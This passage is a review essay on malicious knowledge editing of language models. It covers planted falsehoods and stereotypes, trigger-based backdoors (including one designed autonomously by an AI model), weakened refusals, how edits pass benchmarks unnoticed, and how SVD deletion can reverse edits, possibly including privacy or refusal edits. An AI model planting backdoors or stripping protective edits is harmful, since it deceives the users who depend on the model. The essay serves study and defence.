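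The table shows how often the models gave the false answer after the edits, averaged over the five models. In the "related question" columns, the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". Before the edits, no model gave the false answer more than 5% of the time on any of these measures.

| Method | Common knowledge: direct question | Related question | Specialist: direct question | Related question |
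|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.6% | 50.4% | 65.2% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 60.2% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 31.6% |
| Claim in the prompt | 92.2% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 53.4% |

The averages combine very different results from different models. On common knowledge, ROME succeeded 90% of the time with Llama 3 but only 45% with Alpaca. Putting the false claim in the prompt worked best, but that doesn't change the weights, so a shared copy of the model would not contain it.

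Youssef and colleagues also describe a study by Ju and colleagues (2024) in which edited models passed false claims to unedited ones during long conversations. The attackers had first trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so the edits alone don't explain why the claims spread.

Chen and colleagues planted stereotypes in the same way, for example that the poor performer in a maths class is female. Editing Llama 3 with ROME raised its rate of stereotyped answers from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. Each test appears to have had only about 25 questions, judging by the percentages.

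A single biased sentence also affected answers about other groups. After a sentence about gender, Llama 3's average bias score rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on gender questions, from 29.6% to 51.1% on race and from 68.0% to 76.0% on religion. The score hardly changed on disability. Fine-tuning one layer had a similar effect.

Chen and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" loss of fairness, but their score isn't enough to show that. The questions don't give enough information to answer them, and every answer other than "unknown" is scored as biased. An edit that replaces "unknown" with "female" may only make the model guess more often. To show prejudice, the researchers would need to check whether the extra guesses follow stereotypes.

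### Hidden triggers

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular piece of text, the trigger, appears in its input. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to assess loans, where an attacker who has planted a backdoor could always get approval by including the trigger in an application. They report that BadEdit, an editing method for planting backdoors, needs as few as 15 examples and takes about two minutes, and that its backdoors remain after fine-tuning.

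Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, tested whether an attacker needs to understand editing. They gave a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek Flash, a description of the backdoor they wanted and left it to work out the edit. The target models had between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters and classified film or business reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make them label positive reviews as negative.

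All 18 attempts worked, taking 16.5 minutes and costing $1.74 on average. With the trigger present, the edited models mislabelled 99.2% of positive reviews of the kind used for the edit and 97.6% of the other kind. The unedited models mislabelled at most 5.1%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall on average, and scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unedited models' scores.

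The experiment used small models, and mislabelling a review is much simpler than writing code with a hidden security flaw. But the result weakens the assumption that an expert must design the edit that creates a backdoor.

### Weakened refusals

An edit can also make a model less likely to refuse. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to write an unethical answer into a model, then asked it other questions. On DangerousQA, a set of harmful questions, 4.7% of the answers changed from ethical to unethical. Another 3.2% were unethical both before and after the edit. Unethical answers increased much more on some topics in NicheHazardQA, a second set of questions.

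The change on DangerousQA is small compared with what jailbreak prompts achieve, but the damage spread beyond the edited question and, according to Youssef and colleagues, reached other topics. DINM tries to do the reverse with a single safe answer.

### A benchmark for malicious edits

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger set of tests covering misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. Most of it consists of questions that require factual knowledge, some needing a single fact and others two to four facts in sequence. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a two-step question might ask which river runs through the city where the tower stands. A model that has absorbed the edit should answer "the Tiber".

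Mao and colleagues tested five editing methods on versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. KN, ROME and MEMIT change the model's weights, IKE puts examples in the prompt, and WISE adds a separate memory. In the table, "success" means the model gave the false answer to a single-fact question.

| Method | Llama 3: success | Locality | Mistral: success | Locality | Qwen2.5: success | Locality |
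|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | – | 24.4% | – | 21.2% | – |
| KN | 21.1% | 95.8% | 23.8% | 95.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| ROME | 99.1% | 41.7% | 87.2% | 50.3% | 99.4% | 41.5% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 36.8% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 99.3% | 42.3% |
| IKE | 60.3% | 64.1% | 77.8% | 66.4% | 87.0% | 54.7% |
| WISE | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

The unedited models already score above 20%, so the measure probably gives credit for partial matches. KN had no useful effect. ROME planted almost every false fact in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 but changed more than half of the answers it should have left unchanged. WISE appears to work perfectly, but an attacker sharing a WISE-edited model would also have to supply the extra memory, which is easier to notice than altered weights.

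Mao and colleagues conclude that in-context methods (they classify WISE as one) succeed more often than methods that change the weights. This is true of WISE but not of IKE, which succeeded less often than ROME on all three models.

The falsehoods were much less effective when a question required several facts. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave every planted fact when asked for it directly, but it reached the answer implied by the false fact on only 21.0% of multi-step questions, up from 15.6% before the edits. WISE raised this share from 13.3% to 47.9%. Updates that resembled real changes over time worked better than invented facts, and with them ROME reached 45.6% on Llama 3.

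The researchers had no access to GPT-4's weights, so they supplied the false facts alongside the question. With the most effective method, GPT-4 reached the false conclusion 69.5% of the time when they supplied one edit and 46.2% when they supplied all 3,000. Mao and colleagues take the high scores of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that stronger models can be more vulnerable. But a capable model is supposed to use the information it receives, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of altering weights.

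The paper also claims that attacks work consistently across misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. Its tables of attack success cover only misinformation.

### Would anyone notice?

To measure stealth, Mao and colleagues gave the edited models general tests. After misinformation edits with ROME, Llama3-8B-Instruct's score fell only from 62.20 to 61.10 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 85.20 to 83.90 on a language-inference test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. A platform that screened models with these tests would have no reason to suspect tampering.

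The edits may still have done other damage. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score about as well as the unedited model did. The test was therefore poorly suited to detecting a loss of knowledge. ROME's low locality scores show that it did disturb other answers, and someone who asked about facts close to the planted one might notice.

Chen and colleagues had reported similar results for Llama 3, but the two studies aren't fully independent. The three rows for bias edits in Mao and colleagues' table are identical to those in the earlier paper, including the margins of error.

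### What editing adds to fine-tuning

The best reply to Youssef and colleagues is that anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version of their paper that fine-tuning can easily undo a model's safety training, sometimes even with harmless data. An attacker who wants a model that no longer refuses therefore hardly needs ROME, so editing should be judged by how much risk it adds to what fine-tuning already poses.

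Editing gives an attacker little advantage in time or data over fine-tuning a single layer, since both can work in minutes or less from one example. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the two methods planted common-knowledge falsehoods in Llama 3 about equally often (90% and 88%), and fine-tuning did better on related questions. The editing method, ROME, was more reliable on the two Mistral models, where fine-tuning succeeded only 29% and 35% of the time.

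Precision is the better argument for treating editing as a separate risk. In the original experiments on GPT-2 XL, ROME left far more neighbouring facts intact than unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer. On Llama 3, however, ROME's locality was only 42%, and Mao and colleagues report no locality score for fine-tuning to compare it with. The backdoor experiment with DeepSeek Flash is stronger evidence of precision, since text that closely resembled the trigger mostly did not activate the backdoor in the edited models.

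Neither knowledge editing nor fine-tuning is clearly harder to detect. On three of Mao and colleagues' four general tests, Llama 3 scored higher when misinformation was planted by fine-tuning than when it was planted by ROME. The fine-tuned model's scores included 62.60 on BoolQ and 85.00 on language inference. On the fourth test, school mathematics, it scored slightly lower (99.20 compared with 99.60). Anyone with the original weights can compare the files and see that an edit changed one small part. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, but the publisher can explain this as ordinary improvement. An attacker could also fine-tune a model openly and hide an edit among the changes.

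Youssef and colleagues reply that existing checks for bias and misinformation test for systematic patterns, which a model with one planted fact may not show. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a model fine-tuned on one fact.

They also argue that editing need not ruin a model. Improved versions of ROME avoid the collapse that some single edits caused, and an attacker may need only one edit, whereas a developer handling deletion requests needs many. A single edit may also be more likely to survive fine-tuning, since Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed a larger share of edits when a model contained more of them.

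Malicious edits could still affect the public even if most people use models such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders can't alter. Youssef and colleagues point out that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their readers and customers then see the output without knowing its source. An employee with access to a company's weights could also edit a proprietary model.

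### Evidence outside the laboratory

The closest thing to a real case is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to verify where models come from. The company used ROME to make GPT-J output the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how the company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J.

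The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks can't detect such edits, but a test of toxic language is unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded PoisonGPT more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Its page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh thought most of the downloaders knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, also describes PoisonGPT as a demonstration.

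None of these works documents anyone using knowledge editing to harm real users. The evidence of harm so far comes from experiments and one publicity stunt. Chen and colleagues write that they "anticipate" that people may already have exploited these methods, but give no example. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful malicious edit would look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

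## Can harmful edits be found and reversed without undoing protective ones?

Anyone who downloaded PoisonGPT could have exposed the planted falsehood by asking who was first on the moon, but only if they had thought to ask. To address this problem, some researchers train classifiers to recognise an edited answer, and others look for traces of the edit in the weights.

### Detecting an edited answer

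In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues describe a detector, later named DEED, for checking a suspect fact. It asks the model about the fact and passes the hidden states and output probabilities to a simple classifier, which labels the answer as edited or unedited. Overconfidence is probably one clue, since Holmov and colleagues found that ROME made GPT-2 XL far more confident in false answers than it had been in true ones. A later detector, KETI, also tries to distinguish harmless updates from edits that introduce misinformation, bias or offensive content.

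Mao and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on GPT-2 XL and report high accuracy on edits made with ROME and MEMIT. They could also detect IKE, which puts the false claim in the prompt, using only the output probabilities. But the classifier did not generalise well to editing methods missing from its training data, which is a problem because an attacker is unlikely to reveal which method they used.

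Youssef and colleagues had noted similar limits a year earlier. Edits made with MALMEN were difficult to detect, especially when the test facts came from a different source than the training facts. Like MEND, MALMEN trains an auxiliary network to make the edits. This detection approach also needs a list of facts to check, so a newspaper could test a model on a few thousand claims about politicians and still miss a planted claim about a vaccine.

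### Finding the trace in the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, start from the edited matrix instead. They use singular value decomposition, the technique that ProFS uses to find toxic directions. It splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to inputs along one direction, vᵢ, and writes its output along another, uᵢ. The size of the piece is σᵢ. A ROME edit adds one piece of the same form to the matrix. The edit has to outweigh the information already stored in the model, so it tends to be large and to appear among the first few pieces.

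In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest components.

The researchers found two signs that can reveal an edited matrix even when no particular fact is under suspicion. One is that the matrix's rows become more alike. In the GPT models, this happens because more than 80% of the rows in a ROME update point in the same direction. The rows' average similarity in GPT-2 XL rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the type of fact. This sign is missing in Llama 3, where about half the rows of the update point one way and half the other.

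The second sign is instability. The researchers deleted between 0 and 15 of the largest pieces and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original, while Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. The paper doesn't report the test's false-alarm rate, and ordinary fine-tuning might also make a model less stable.

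Another method, EditScope, tries to recover the planted answer. It feeds the model five meaningless tokens and trains one layer, keeping the edited matrix fixed, until the model outputs the planted answer. The training set has 600 matrices, each with a different edit. On new ROME edits, EditScope recovered the planted answer 91–99% of the time across four models. It was nearly as accurate on types of fact missing from its training set.

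EditScope also exceeded 99% on MEND edits. On MEMIT edits it reached 91% with Qwen2.5 but only 66% with Mistral, and on AlphaEdit edits it was below 3%. Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit makes the planted answer less dominant in the weights. An attacker could avoid EditScope by using AlphaEdit.

Identifying the edited fact also requires knowing its type, since a planted answer such as "Glasgow" could be a false birthplace, headquarters or place of death. A separate classifier picked the correct type from 30 options in 65% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% by chance.

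The claim that EditScope works without the original weights also needs qualification. The 600 training matrices appear to be copies of the original matrix with one edit each, so whoever made them had the original and could have found a suspect edit by subtracting it from the suspect matrix. A defender who has only the suspect model would have to add training edits on top of the unknown one, which is a harder problem.

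### Restoring the original answer

The defender can reverse an edit without any training by deleting the k largest pieces of the edited matrix. Suppose the original matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and an edit adds 10 to the top left entry. The largest piece of the edited matrix then has rows (11, 0) and (0, 0), and deleting it leaves rows (0, 0) and (0, 2).

| Key | Original output | After the edit | After deleting the largest piece |
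|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (11, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Removing the edit leaves the other key unaffected but also removes the original value stored in the same direction. In a language model, other layers may still supply the original fact. This may explain why the method is better at removing planted answers than at restoring original ones.

The next table shows the best result for each model with one edit at a time. An answer counts as restored if the model's next token is the same as before the edit.

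| Method and model | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME, Llama 3 (8B) | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 1 | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| MEMIT, Mistral (7B) | 54 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
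| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% | – |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2,162 | 64% | – |

The headline figure of 94% therefore comes from the oldest and smallest model. The method also restored 47–67% of the original answers after MEMIT made 1,000 edits in one batch, and 63–81% after AlphaEdit did the same.

These results contradict Mao and colleagues' claim that changes to the weights are difficult to revert without the original model. But a defender would probably restore fewer answers than the table shows, because the researchers chose the number of pieces to delete by checking which number restored the most answers. The choice hardly matters for ROME, since deleting 15 pieces works about as well as the best setting on all four models. With MEND, however, deleting two pieces from GPT-J instead of one lowers the share of restored answers from 71% to 11%. A defender who doesn't know the editing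 method cannot easily tell how many pieces to delete.

Checking only the next token can also count an output as restored when the rest of it differs from the original. Before one of the edits, Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After the reversal it wrote "for the New York Jets", which counts as restored because it begins with the same token.

Deleting 15 pieces after a ROME edit did not lower Llama 3's scores on six general tests. But reversing an AlphaEdit edit in the same model required deleting more than half of the 4,096 pieces in each edited matrix, and the tests did not cover that case.

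### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest pieces removes useful edits as well as harmful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only the edits they choose. They assume that each edit depends mainly on a small share of the numbers in the largest pieces, so that different edits overlap little.

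The method multiplies each number in the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ of those pieces by a "gate" between 0 and 1, and trains the gates on questions about the facts to reverse. Because the original model is unavailable, the training target is the output of a copy of the edited model with the largest pieces deleted. A penalty discourages changes to the hidden states at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name. The method also rescales each vector to its original length, which helps preserve the other edits.

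Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and then reversed 50 of them. They compared their method ("selective") with deleting the largest pieces ("global") and with using AlphaEdit to write the original answers back ("re-edit"). Each cell gives the percentages for global, re-edit and selective, in that order. As before, only the next token has to match.

| Data, model and original editing method | Chosen edits reversed | Other edits kept |
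|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL, ROME | 95 / 85 / 96 | 21 / 85 / 74 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3, ROME | 79 / 76 / 76 | 31 / 91 / 84 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 51 / 51 / 50 | 35 / 79 / 57 |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99 / 99 / 97 | 4 / 47 / 77 |
| zsRE, Llama 3, ROME | 79 / 61 / 73 | 4 / 86 / 87 |
| zsRE, Llama 3, MEMIT | 57 / 38 / 47 | 4 / 47 / 49 |

Selective reversal keeps far more of the other edits than global reversal does. On zsRE it also usually kept more of them than re-editing did, but on CounterFact re-editing disturbed them less in all twelve combinations of model and method in the main results. On Llama 3 edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, selective reversal lost between 43% and 51% of the edits it was meant to keep.

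Some of the success on the chosen edits was also there before the reversal. The questions were rephrased versions of the ones used for editing, and on CounterFact the edited Llama 3 already gave the original next token for 28% of the facts edited with ROME.

Reversing one edit at a time disturbs the others less than reversing many together. In Llama 3 edited with SimIE, another locate-then-edit method, 93% of the other CounterFact edits survived a single reversal, compared with 80% when the researchers reversed 50 at once.

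Reversal works less well on the exact wording of the original edit. On Mistral, the difference between the reversed model and the pretrained one (measured by KL divergence) was 0.10 for the rephrased questions used in training. For the original editing prompts, the reversal removed much of the edit's effect but not all of it, reducing the difference from 7.21 to 1.42.

Jiang and colleagues justify training on a single token by arguing that the first word largely determines the rest of the answer. Their own test supports this only moderately. When forced to begin with the original first token, the edited models matched the original output on 37–57% of the tokens that followed.

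The method also requires identifying which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already done this, and they leave the effect of detection errors to future work.

### The risk to protective edits

A technique that restores the original answer after a harmful edit might also restore a deleted email address or remove a refusal. The experiments in both papers used factual edits, so this is an inference, but there are good reasons to expect it. PAE, PME and DELMAN all use MEMIT's formula, and MEMIT's edits are at least partly reversible. The model probably also stores addresses outside the edited layers.

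Refusals may be easier to undo than deletions, because an attacker needs only an answer that complies, whereas recovering a deleted phone number requires every digit. The studies counted only the first token. In the MEMIT experiments on single edits, the planted answer remained in 2–6% of cases at the best settings.

Protective edits may also leave a stronger trace than factual ones. PME can give hundreds of people the same dummy address, and DELMAN links many harmful words to similar refusals. If those edits push the layer's output in similar directions, they may concentrate in a few large pieces, which would make them easier to find and delete together.

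Edits that remove something from a matrix should be safer from this attack. ProFS removes toxic directions from the output of W, so no piece of the edited matrix can produce output along those directions, and deleting pieces cannot bring the directions back. An attacker would have to restore them another way, such as by fine-tuning.

Selective reversal doesn't resolve the conflict, because an attacker can use it too. It requires knowing which fact was edited. A stalker looking for someone's address already knows the name, but a person trying to clean up a model has to discover which facts were planted. An attacker also has little reason to preserve the other edits, so the cruder global method may be enough. A defender who uses that method to remove planted misinformation could also remove a developer's privacy edits, since it left only 4–52% of the other edits in place in Jiang and colleagues'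 main experiments.

### Who controls the weights?

The balance between protection and misuse depends on who has access to the model.

| Setting | Who can edit | Who can inspect and reverse edits | What protective edits can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider and staff with access to the weights | The provider; users can only test the outputs | Make it harder for users to extract data or get harmful answers |
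| Openly released weights | The developer before release, then anyone in their own copy | Anyone with a copy | Reduce accidental leaks and casual misuse |
| A third party's modified copy | The third party, then anyone who downloads the copy | Anyone with the copy, most easily by comparing it with the original | Help only if the third party has kept them |

Protective edits are most useful in a hosted model, because users have no access to the weights and cannot undo an edit by deleting parts of a matrix. They can still rephrase their questions. The provider has little need for the reversal methods. If an employee plants a harmful edit, the provider can restore a clean copy of the weights and reapply the protective edits, provided it has kept a record of them, which would itself contain sensitive information.

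Youssef and colleagues also point out in the position paper that an attacker could intercept a user's prompts to a hosted model and add false claims to them, as IKE does. Their group has reversed such edits by training special tokens that restore the model's original answers. But these tokens must be in the model's vocabulary, and a user of a hosted model cannot add them.

When model weights are openly released, an edit cannot stop someone determined to remove it. If the developer has already released an unedited version, people can use that instead of reversing the edit, so editing before the first release is much more useful than issuing a corrected version later. The edit can still protect people when those using the model have no wish to tamper with it. For example, a shop that runs the model as a customer service assistant would be less likely to give out a stranger's phone number by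 accident.

Harmful edits are hardest to rule out in a third party's copy of a model. If the copy is supposed to be identical to the original, comparing the files will expose any change, but if the third party has fully fine-tuned it, a harmful edit would be hidden among many other changes. Tracing and selective reversal would be most useful in this case, but the main experiments in both papers used standard models that were not fine-tuned after editing. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the original developer's protective edits.

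Youssef and colleagues rate the people who build or fine-tune models as the least vulnerable to malicious edits, because they have the skills to check where a model came from. They rate indirect users, such as readers of an article written with an edited model, as the most vulnerable. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not the result of a survey or experiment.

### Signatures, provenance and tamper resistance

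A developer can sign a model's files with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the files haven't changed since. This would reliably expose an altered copy passed off as the original. It would also keep anyone from removing privacy edits or refusals unnoticed before the model reaches an honest user, and nobody would need to understand how the edits work.

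But a signature only identifies the signer. The publisher of PoisonGPT could have signed it as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. A signature also cannot reveal an edit that an employee made before signing, and it doesn't stop an attacker from altering a private copy.

Provenance records would cover models that someone has legitimately changed. In the position paper, Youssef and colleagues propose that platforms or third parties verify whether a published model results from the fine-tuning its publisher describes. This would address their example of a news summariser with a hidden political falsehood. The most direct check is to repeat the training, but this is expensive, and small differences between computers can produce slightly different weights. A verifier would have to decide how much difference to allow, and an edit to a single matrix might fall within that limit.

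They also suggest a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge" for publishers who disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they changed. Honest publishers could use it to explain their updates, but a malicious one could leave out the harmful edit. Full disclosure would be a mistake for privacy edits, since a public list of deleted addresses would show an attacker whose data to look for. A publisher could instead state that it had made privacy edits and give the details only to an auditor.

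Tamper resistance would go further by making unauthorised edits fail. Youssef and colleagues propose training models so that any edit made without a private key damages their general abilities. If this worked, it could protect both kinds of user, because deleting the pieces that hold a protective edit would also be an unauthorised change. But a hospital that downloaded the model could remove a patient's details from its own copy only if the developer gave it the key or made the edit for it.

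Youssef and colleagues present these measures as research directions and do not test them. They concede that key-controlled editing may be hard to achieve. It would have to withstand fine-tuning and every editing method, while an attacker would need only one method that left the model usable. It also would not protect models whose ordinary, editable weights are already public.
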